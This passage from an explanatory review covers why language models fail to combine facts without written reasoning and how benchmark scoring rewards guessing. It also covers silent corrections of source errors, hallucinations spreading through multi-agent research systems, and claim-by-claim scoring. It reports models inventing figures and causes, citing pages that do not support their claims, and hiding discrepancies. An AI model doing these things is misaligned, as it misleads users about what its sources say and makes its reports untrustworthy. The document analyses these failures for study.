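A second test in *ImplicitHop* also put all the facts in the prompt, but the models did far worse. The prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connected pairs, such as AB-CD, and the models had to name a point exactly one, two or three hops from a starting point. The three main models correctly named a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but a point two hops away only 9–40% of the time. About one point in seven is exactly two hops away in such a network, so a random guess would be right about 14% of the time.

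The difference lies in how much the model has to search. A question about a Wikidata chain names the relation to follow at each step, such as "director", and each relation leads to only one answer. In the network, the connections have no names, and each point has about three neighbours, any of which could be the next step. The model also has to find the shortest distance, so a point at the end of a two-step path does not count if it is also connected directly to the start. The model must therefore find candidates and rule some out before it writes anything. The labels are random letters, so general knowledge doesn't help.

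Tasks that required the complete set of points were even harder. At two or more hops, the models counted the points correctly at most 16% of the time and listed them all correctly at most 12%. Many real documents are structured more like the network than the chain. For example, to find every company in a set of filings that is linked to another through exactly one intermediary, a model must follow many paths and discard most of them.

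### A stricter check on what the model knows

*ImplicitHop* accepted a fact as known after one correct answer. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) counted a combined question only if the model met two conditions, which the paper calls gates. First, the model had to answer correctly under every rewording of each fact. Second, it had to answer each sub-question correctly on its own, in the form that the combined question would need. The rewording requirement removed 15–44% of the questions that would have passed on the sub-questions alone.

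The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the questions were about historical dates. A model had to identify which of two events came first, put several events in order, or pick out those that fell within a period. These are comparisons, like the one between the Brooklyn Bridge and the Eiffel Tower, and most need no bridge entity. A late first hop is therefore a less natural explanation for these failures than for those on the question about "Imagine".

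Three of the models had similar factual knowledge, giving the right answer to 88–90% of single-fact questions. On combined questions about two events more than 50 years apart, they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time after passing both gates. The samples were very small, with 17, 25 and 19 questions respectively. The difference between 0% and 12% could easily be chance. The 47%, which is nine errors in 19 questions, is harder to dismiss, but the other tests in the paper give a less dramatic picture:

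| Model | Single facts right | Failed: two events | Failed: larger set of short date questions | Failed: harder date questions | Failed: science and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 12.0% | 10.8% | 50.4% | 26.5% |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88.0% | 47.4% | 16.4% | 40.2% | 23.9% |

On the larger set of date questions, which had 360 questions for each model, DeepHermes failed only 16.4% of the time. Qwen3 did clearly better than the other two models on the larger and harder sets of date questions, so models with about the same knowledge can differ widely in how well they combine it. The difference nearly disappears on the mixed science and history questions, though each model answered only about 90 to 100 of these.

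Some answers were wrongly recorded as failures. In one printed example, Qwen3 was asked what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing, and it answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight. That is correct, but the answer key had the Cuban Missile Crisis. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the larger set and the mixed set, and attributed 28% to formatting or scoring. The automated judge also tended to reject good answers. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it accepted only about 56% of the answers that a human annotator accepted. The true failure rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table.

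Failures became more common as the number of events grew. Qwen2.5 failed 69.8% of the questions that needed four dates and 81.1% of those that needed eight. The type of question mattered too. With four events, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of the 13 questions that asked which event came after a given one, but 92.9% of the 14 that asked for all four in order. A ranking is easier to get wrong because one misplaced event makes the whole answer wrong.

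Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 invented facts about family trees, places and quantities, but it still often failed to combine them. It answered every sub-question correctly for only 36 of 165 problems, and it got the combined question wrong in 28 of those 36. The figure of 28 comes from the results for each type of problem, but the paper gives an overall failure rate of 88.9%, which would be 32. The much larger models in *ImplicitHop* answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, so how much supplied facts help seems to depend on both the model and the task.

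### Whether exposure closes the gap

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what text the leading models were trained on. Researchers who train a model from scratch can choose its training text, so they can test whether a model that can recall each fact can also combine them once that text includes examples of facts being combined.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained small models on biographies of all these people. For one group, some of the training text also combined two facts, for example by giving the birthday of a person's friend. The others appeared only in text that stated single facts.

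Without the combined text, the models correctly answered about 97% of single-fact questions and almost no two-hop questions. With it, they correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about people in the exposed group, even when later training on questions and answers left those people out. For people outside that group, they never got more than 2% right. Three-hop scores stayed near zero for everyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

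The form of the combined text also mattered. Text that named the friend did not, on its own, raise scores above 2%, but text that left the friend unnamed raised them to between 54% and 71%, perhaps because it required the same unstated step as the test questions.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 artificial facts and many two-hop combinations of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had been part of a combination in training, even if the first had not. It failed if the second fact had appeared only by itself.

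One explanation is that learning a single fact doesn't train a model's upper layers to look it up. The lower layers work out the answer, and the upper layers only pass it on. But when the fact comes second in a chain, the upper layers have to look it up.

If this is right, a model should do better if it can use its lower layers again for the second hop. A looped transformer can do this because it runs the same layers more than once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested looped models on text drawn from Wikidata. The models correctly answered 62–79% of the questions whose second fact had never been combined with another fact in training.

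Looping does not always work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), neither a standard transformer nor a looped one correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions whose bridge entity had never been a bridge in training. The number of two-hop training sentences per fact may explain why these results differ from those of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Zhang and Chen used two or four and note that looped models can succeed with many more, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues used about seven.

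Zhang and Chen then built models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a word. Two of their three designs answered almost all of these questions when training scored only the final answer. Under ordinary training, which scores the prediction of every token, the best design reached an average peak of 78% and then got worse at combining the facts, although it could still recall both.

Direct practice can reduce the gap in existing models too. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 further training on date questions with two and four events, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its failure rate on four-event questions fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while its knowledge of single facts barely changed. On eight-event questions, which it had not practised, the rate fell only from 81.1% to 74.2%. When a longer training run included eight-event questions, that rate fell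 to 36.0%. Training the model to imitate written reasoning slightly raised its failure rate on four-event questions, to 76.9%.

### Whether larger models close it

Model size made no difference in the experiment by Karmim and colleagues, where models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all correctly answered about 1% of two-hop questions about unexposed people. These models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on artificial text.

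In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on at least one trillion tokens of ordinary web text. The prompt contained all the facts needed to answer. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The question asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and most of the models did little better. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, scoring about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Allen-Zhu tested the models before they were trained to follow instructions and reason, so finished products should do better.

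More recent commercial models perform much better, even when they have to answer from memory. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested them on unlikely combinations of facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 3.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 34%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

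For the Gemini and Opus scores, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models more computation without letting them write anything useful. Without the numbers, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%. There is also a small chance that Gemini used hidden reasoning, because its reasoning cannot be switched off in the normal way. Opus 4 scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5.

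These results don't contradict the training experiments. Few texts combine Tesla's age at death with the periodic table, but famous people and chemical elements appear in many sentences that combine other facts about them. The unexposed people in the experiment by Karmim and colleagues appeared in no sentences that combined facts about them. Real models may therefore still fail on subjects that training text mentions only in isolated statements.

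In September 2026, Rohan Subramani found in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could combine more facts without writing any steps than earlier models could. In one question, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts. When the question replaced "Belgrade" with a description of the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time. Replacing "the Danube" with the longest river through Ulm lowered this to 62%, and then replacing "Ulm" with Einstein's birthplace lowered it to 20%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on the Belgrade version and no more than 4% on the others.

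Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal and used only 24 prompts, but other measurements agree. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning, measured by how long a person would take, has doubled about every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds much higher scores for Astra on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including chains of look-ups.

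The reason for Astra's improvement is uncertain. Subramani suspects looping, which would give the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would fit the training experiments, but the looped design comes from journalists' reports, and OpenAI has not documented it. In an article about those reports, Sebastian Raschka points out that a larger ordinary model also does more hidden computation before each token. Whatever the reason, the gap has narrowed a good deal in the strongest models, but every model tested so far still fails once the chain is long enough.

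### What chain of thought changes

When a model writes "The director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg" before it answers, the bridge entity, Spielberg, becomes part of the text. The model makes a new pass through all its layers for each later token, and his name is available from the first layer. The second hop is then an ordinary question about a named person, so it no longer matters how late the first hop finished. Allen-Zhu describes this as turning reasoning over stored knowledge into reasoning over the context, which is easier.

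Press and colleagues found that chain of thought narrowed the compositionality gap. Their own method, self-ask, improved on chain of thought by having the model write out and answer each follow-up question before returning to the original one. Using a search engine to answer the follow-up questions raised accuracy further.

On Greenblatt's questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right. With reasoning, it correctly answered 96.8% of the questions that took two, three or four hops. Without reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31% of the two-hop questions right. A model that knew single facts with 99.7% accuracy and always connected them correctly would score about 99% even on four-hop questions, so reasoning closed most of the gap between knowing the facts and connecting them, but not quite all of it.

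Yu and colleagues turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which allowed up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. This fixed 23 of 32 earlier failures (72%) on questions about four or more events. Better recall probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the model's score on single facts fell from 87.7% to 82.3%. Failures at putting events in order dropped to 4.0%, but the model still failed 53.1% of the questions that asked which events came before or after a given one.

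A model can also write several sentences and still skip the step. In their main tests, Yu and colleagues already requested one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer in the standard prompt, but the models still made all those errors. A short explanation can restate the question or give a general reason without including the two dates.

The order of sentences matters too, because a model writes from left to right and a fact on the page can help only with what comes after it. If a paragraph claims that the Eiffel Tower is older than the Brooklyn Bridge and then gives the dates, the model made the comparison before it had written either date. A phrase such as "the film's director, born in 1946" also skips a step, because the model gives the year without first naming the director. A model that reasons before it writes may have worked out such links in advance, but a long report can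 contain dozens of them, and the finished prose does not show which ones it worked out.

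## Why models fill gaps between facts and carry the errors forward

When a model can't work out how two facts are related, it often writes a plausible relation instead of saying so or leaving the relation out. Kalai and colleagues show the same behavior with a single fact. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

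They blame this partly on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an *abstention*, meaning a statement such as "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers use these scores to compare and improve their models, so training is likely to favour guessing.

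Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth grades on a scale, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Adding separate tests for hallucination may not help much, because a model that always guesses will still beat an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure on the tests that dominate the leaderboards. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

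### What a penalty for wrong answers changes

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9 points. (The paper prints 2 points for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams already take off marks for wrong answers.

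The same calculation applies to a linking claim that no source states. Suppose a user gives a model two documents about a museum and asks why visitor numbers fell in the spring. One document reports the fall, and the other says that ticket prices went up in January. Neither gives a reason for the fall, but the price rise is an obvious candidate. Say it has a 60% chance of being the cause. If wrong answers carry no penalty, blaming the price rise scores 0.6 points on average, and abstaining scores 0. The guess still averages 0.2 points with a penalty of 1 point, but it averages −0.6 with a penalty of 3.

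The incentive to guess would disappear if the answer key gave "the documents don't say" as the right answer, but the question writer would have to notice the gap first. In a long report, the guess may be just the word "because" between two accurate statements. Even if the price rise was the cause, the claim is still a hallucination, because neither document supports it. A report can also lose marks for leaving the cause out, since benchmarks for research reports, such as DRACO, penalise omissions.

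### How often current models guess

The argument about scoring explains why models might guess but not how often they do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares models, measures this with questions on business, law, health, software and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

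The rate excludes right answers. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

Current models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published three weeks later, reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort.

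A model that guesses more can get more questions right. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its hallucination rate implies that it answered about 5% wrongly. The published scores for Opus 5.5 imply about 65% right and 17% wrong. Without a penalty for wrong answers, Opus leads by 7 points. The benchmark's main score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a 50% threshold, and on that score Carbon leads by 54 to 48. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Carbon would score about 44 and Opus about 13. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the user.

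These models are tested on much the same public benchmarks, so the spread from 4% to 59% suggests that scoring is only one influence on how often a model guesses. The rate can also change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. Some leaderboards have started to reward models for not guessing. In the general index that Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations for 5%.

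AA-Omniscience tests recall of single facts. A model that declines to guess a date may still invent a cause for an event, and these figures don't measure how often that happens.

### When learned expectations override the text

Models also make mistakes when the prompt contains everything they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Training text often connects short distances with walking, and that association outweighs the purpose of the trip.

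Hu and colleagues describe this as a competition between two associations. One leads to the answer that the prompt supports, and the other is a shortcut that training text has made familiar. Under their assumptions,

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (f₁ / f₂) × (c₁ / c₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are how often the shortcut and the right association appear in training, and c₁ and c₂ are how strongly each leads to its answer. If the two are equally strong but the shortcut is 20 times as common, the model should favour the wrong answer by at least about 20 to 1.

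This result depends heavily on the assumption that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates. If that were always true, models would hardly ever follow an unusual instruction. Hu and colleagues say that the assumption fits cases where the two cues rarely occur together in training. When they often occur together, the model may have learned which one matters. This is consistent with the experiments on two-hop questions, in which models had the most trouble combining facts that had never appeared together.

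To test the idea, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. The models also answered separate questions about the facts they needed. In the version that gave only the two names to choose from, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models made many of the errors despite answering the separate questions correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain them all.

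A second set of 500 questions covered everyday choices like the one about the car wash. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Every question included a tempting wrong answer, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The errors show that a model can be given the relevant premise and still answer as if it were missing.

### Silent corrections

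Sometimes the learned expectation is right and the source is wrong. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher asks for a summary, and the model writes that Confucius was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is true, but it hides the student's mistake from the teacher.

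Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced some of the names with similar but false ones, such as Bohr for Einstein. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small Llama models, to summarise the texts, rephrase them and answer questions about them. They counted an output as a harmful correction if it replaced the false name with the original. A simple instruction cut the rate of harmful corrections by about half. The rate was low in some settings but tended to rise with model size, which agrees with Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that larger models more often give the memorised answer when the prompt contradicts it.

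All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The problem matters for synthesis because people often compare documents to find where they disagree. Suppose a contract gives the wrong year for a well-known statute and a letter gives the right one. If the model silently corrects the contract, its summary will list the right year for both documents and report that they agree. Each date in the summary is true, but the claim that the documents agree is false, and the summary omits the discrepancy that a lawyer was looking for.

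### One invented figure in a three-step system

Errors in a single answer stop there, but in a system of several agents they can spread, because each agent's output becomes the next one's source. Suppose a user asks a deep research system which of two cities expanded its bus fleet faster. The web page for the first city, Northtown, says only that the fleet "grew substantially" last year. The search agent summarizes the page as saying that the fleet grew by 18%, and links to it.

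The researcher receives this summary but not the page. It also has an accurate summary of Southport's page, which gives the fleet's growth as 12%. The researcher notes that Northtown's fleet grew 1.5 times as fast as Southport's. The arithmetic is correct, and the note matches both summaries. The orchestrator then puts the comparison in the final report and cites both cities' pages.

Only the searcher invented anything, but the report now has two unsupported claims, the 18% and the comparison, and cites a page that never contained the figure. The citation makes the figure look better supported than it is, because neither later agent opened the link. If an editor notices the problem and deletes the 18%, the comparison may well stay in, along with any recommendation based on it.

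Each later agent could have removed the figure. If k later steps each independently catch a share c of the errors that reach them, the share that survives is (1 − c)ᵏ. Two steps that each catch half would let through a quarter. But the researcher and the orchestrator both depend on the searcher's summary, so c may be close to zero at both steps for this error. Adding a third agent that reads the same summary would change very little.

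### How often research agents build on earlier errors

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors carried forward in six deep research systems. They reconstructed each run from what the system displayed as it worked, and divided it into rounds of planning, searching and summarising. They then split the text into small claims and planned actions. An automated checker compared each claim with the pages the system had retrieved, and judged whether each planned action relied on an earlier hallucination.

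The benchmark has 100 tasks. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 questions that had produced the most hallucinations in two other research systems. They made the other 25 unanswerable by changing a detail, such as a date, in a solvable question. The results below are therefore probably worse than they would be on ordinary requests. The last two columns cover 25 short-answer questions each, and a system got credit if either of two attempts was right.

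| System | Claims no retrieved page supports | Claims with the wrong citation | Planned actions built on a hallucination | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 12% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible | 24% | 8% |
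| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% | 0% | 80% |

The last two columns support the argument about guessing. Gemini identified none of the unanswerable questions. Salesforce's system identified 80% of them, but it also rejected about the same share of the answerable questions, so a rejection tells a user almost nothing about whether a question has an answer. Even in runs where Zhan and colleagues found no earlier hallucination, the commercial systems often invented an answer at the end.

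Zhan and colleagues studied how errors spread by linking two hallucinations when the later one seemed to follow from the earlier one. In Gemini and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that started such a chain occurred in the first third of the run. They conclude that early errors make later steps more vulnerable.

The figure is less striking than it looks, because the start of a chain comes before the rest and so tends to fall early whatever the cause. If someone scattered errors at random through a run and paired them up, the earlier one of each pair would fall in the first third about 56% of the time. A link between two errors also doesn't prove that one caused the other, because a model with a mistaken belief may state it in several places independently. Salesforce's system showed a different pattern, with more than 40% of its errors in the last third.

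By contrast, the rates in the fourth column are low. At most 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier hallucination, which suggests that invented claims seldom misdirect what these systems do next. But the column doesn't count errors that reach the report without affecting a planned action, such as the 18% in the bus example. The percentage is also a share of all planned actions, including those that came before any error, so it doesn't show how many of the hallucinations affected later actions.

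### Repeated editing of one document

Errors can also build up when a model works on the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, with files including descriptions of textile patterns and 3D objects. After 20 interactions, the leading models of spring 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the other models did worse.

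A steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction would produce the same total, since 0.986²⁰ is about 0.75. The real losses were less even, because the models made occasional severe errors and gave no sign of them. That makes spot checks less reliable. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few versions may stop checking before the first serious error, and every later version will then start from the damaged file.

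These results come from models several months older than the best current ones, and much of the content was structured files, where one wrong value can damage a large part of the result. The rate may be lower for ordinary prose. Still, 20 rounds of edits is not unusual for a report that several people revise.

### When a later step catches the error

Many early errors never reach the reader. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in most of its sentences, but Hirsch and colleagues traced few of the errors in the final reports to it. Their tracing method may partly explain why they found so few. The orchestrator's stronger model may also have detected some of the bad notes, or it may have dropped many errors by chance, because it used only part of what it received.

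Li and colleagues planted the false names themselves, so their experiment gives more direct evidence that a model can repair a false statement in its input. Such repairs mislead a teacher about a student's essay, but they would be useful in a research system, where a later agent might restore a name that an earlier one got wrong. The later agent can do this only if it has learned the right fact and recalls it unprompted. That is likely for Einstein but unlikely for the size of a bus fleet, and models invent details most often about obscure subjects.

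For obscure facts, the later agent needs evidence that hasn't passed through the earlier one, such as the original page or a fresh search. More material alone isn't enough. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator received page summaries as well as the researcher's answers, and nearly all its sentences still had a mistake.

One reason may be that agents make poor use of evidence that they find late or that few other passages repeat. Zhan and colleagues found that the systems drew heavily on the pages they retrieved first and much less on later ones, even when the later pages were more relevant. The researchers also grouped similar passages together. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the systems ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. For both reasons, a single late page that contradicts an early, often repeated mistake is more likely to be ignored.

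An agent that recalculates the comparison between Northtown and Southport from the notes will get the same result and may treat it as confirmed. To find the error, the agent has to open Northtown's page and look for the 18%.

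## Kinds of error in answers built from several facts

Anyone who opens Northtown's page can see that the 18% isn't there. Many errors in combining facts are harder to find, because every fact in the sentence is correct and only the connection between them is wrong. The table lists eight kinds of error, with invented examples.

| Kind of error | Facts in the sources | Claim in the answer | Visible sign | Check |
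|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged identities: facts about two people or things appear as facts about one | One Anna Berg is a chemist who won a prize in 2009. Another is a novelist born in Oslo. | Anna Berg, born in Oslo, won a chemistry prize in 2009. | A common name, or dates and jobs that fit badly together | Match each source to one person by birth date, employer or place |
| Mismatched figures: the numbers differ in year, unit or population | Northtown had 40 burglaries per 10,000 homes in 2019. Southport had 30 per 10,000 residents in 2024. | Burglary is more common in Northtown. | Two numbers without a year and unit for each | Write the year, unit and population beside each number |
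| Wrong order of events | The chief executive resigned on 28 April. The product recall began on 3 May. | The chief executive resigned after the recall began. | "After", "then" or "following" without dates | Put the dates on a timeline |
| Unsupported cause | A school bought laptops in 2024. Its exam results rose in 2025. | The laptops improved exam results. | "Because", "led to", or a verb such as "improved" | Find a passage that states the cause, not just the two events |
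| Generalisation wider than its cases | Two Danish trials found that a drug reduced migraines in women over 50. | The drug reduces migraines. | No group, place or number of cases | List the cases and compare them with the subject of the sentence |
| Conflict between sources smoothed over | Police counted 200 marchers. The organisers counted 2,000. | About 1,000 people marched. | One figure with several citations | Look up the figure in each source separately |
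| Citation that supports half the sentence | An article reports that a bridge closed in June. | The bridge closed in June for repairs costing £4 million (citing the article). | One citation for two or more claims | Split the sentence and look for each part in the source |
| Omitted fact that reverses the conclusion | Loan A costs 3% for six months and 9% after that. Loan B costs 5% throughout. | At 3%, Loan A is the cheaper choice for five years. | Often none, or a firm recommendation with no conditions | Search the sources for exceptions, later updates and contrary results |

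The burglary comparison may look like a small slip, but it gets the answer backwards. If the average home has 2.5 people, 40 burglaries per 10,000 homes is 16 per 10,000 residents, so Southport's rate is nearly twice Northtown's. Even after that correction, the figures are five years apart. (Mixed units also cause bugs when a program combines several components.)

The table includes omissions, although they aren't hallucinations, because leaving out a fact can make the conclusion false even when every other sentence is accurate.

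### Examples from real research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports about their own fields. One report gave a correlation of 0.798 between positive emotions, such as hope and enjoyment, and students' engagement, and added that negative emotions such as anxiety reduced participation. The correlation is real, but the study had treated all the emotions as a single measure, so it could not support either claim.

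A model can mix up studies, just as it can mix up people. A report on HIV prevention stated that in 2024 the PILLAR trial found that 75% of US participants preferred an injected drug to daily pills. The trial was not due to finish until December 2025, and the press release the report cited covered other groups of patients. Other studies had found similar preferences, which made the figure plausible.

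A half-supported sentence can be wrong by a single word. One report described several sets of test questions as multi-hop and cited a paper that used them all, but one set, Natural Questions, is generally regarded as single-hop. The citation supported everything except "multi-hop", and the researchers' automated checker accepted the sentence.

Another report stated that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is the most promising way to schedule construction work under changing conditions. Recent reviews call it promising but do not show that it is better than the alternatives.

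People generalise too widely as well. SciFact, an older benchmark of claims based on sentences in scientific papers, includes the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer and labels it true. The study behind that label found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and the disease, but other research links a rare variant to higher risk.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

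Evaluations of long answers often split the text into small claims and check each one separately. *FActScore* (2023) is a widely used version of this method. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compares them with a source such as Wikipedia. The score for one text is

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

Under *FActScore*, a biography with 18 of its 20 claims supported scores 90%. A model's overall score is its average over the questions it answers. In the original tests on biographies, InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and Perplexity's search-based system 71%.

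The method shows which claims are wrong, but it doesn't measure omissions, so a biography with only two safe facts can score 100%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the score: there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap.

These assumptions often fail in synthesis. In a report with 50 claims, a false main conclusion lowers the score by 2 points, the same as a wrong date in a minor aside. If the sources include both the police's and the organisers' counts of the marchers, an answer can state either number as settled fact and still get credit.

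Splitting a text into claims can catch a false link that the text states outright. "The Eiffel Tower is older than the Brooklyn Bridge" is a separate claim, so the earlier example, with two correct dates and a false conclusion, would score two out of three. The method is less reliable when the text only implies the link.

### The Dick Hanley biography

Chiang and Lee (2024) were the first to demonstrate this blind spot clearly, in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked Llama 2 13B, an open model, to write a biography of Dick Hanley from Wikipedia passages. According to the answer, Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

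Wikipedia has pages on two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. A checker that takes the claims one at a time will find support for the birth on one page and for the death on the other. Every other claim in the paragraph also has support on one of the two pages, so the biography scores 100% even though it combines two different men.

The false claim is that the swimmer and the coach are the same person. The paragraph only implies this, by using one name throughout, so the claim never appears in the list of claims to check. Citations don't solve the problem, because each sentence can cite a page that fully supports it. Chiang and Lee point out that citation recall has the same weakness as FActScore.

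Their alternative, D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambiguated"), first sorts the claims into groups. Two claims belong together if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they were about the same person. The next step is to find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and check all of the group's claims against that page alone:

D-FActScore = claims supported by their own group's page ÷ all claims

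All the claims about Hanley form one group. If the swimmer's page is the best match, the birth in 1936 counts as supported but the death in 1970 does not. In another case, a model wrote about the explorer John Hemming but gave him a school and a physics degree that belonged to two other John Hemmings. That biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by more than one Wikipedia page. For each name, a model received five short passages covering about 2.2 people on average and wrote a biography with citations. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

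| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop in points | People whose facts it used | People it appeared to describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

D-FActScore was 8 to 16 points lower than FActScore for the two open models and 6 points lower for ChatGPT. The last two columns help explain why the gap was smaller for ChatGPT. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person in its passages, while Llama nearly always wrote a single biography, even when its facts came from several people.

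The choice of score also changed the models' ranking. Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it was good at copying sentences from the passages, but Tulu was better at distinguishing between people and scored higher on D-FActScore. Model size made little difference when Chiang and Lee automatically scored the answers for all 500 names, with Llama 2 70B getting 86.4% on D-FActScore and the 13B version 86.0%.

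These drops are probably larger than they would be for ordinary biographies, because the test used only names that are easy to confuse. All three models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models merge identities.

D-FActScore also covers only one kind of false link. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and it is clear which city and mountain are meant, but the mountain's height does not explain the city's population. Chiang and Lee left errors of this kind to future work.

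### Merged facts in current systems

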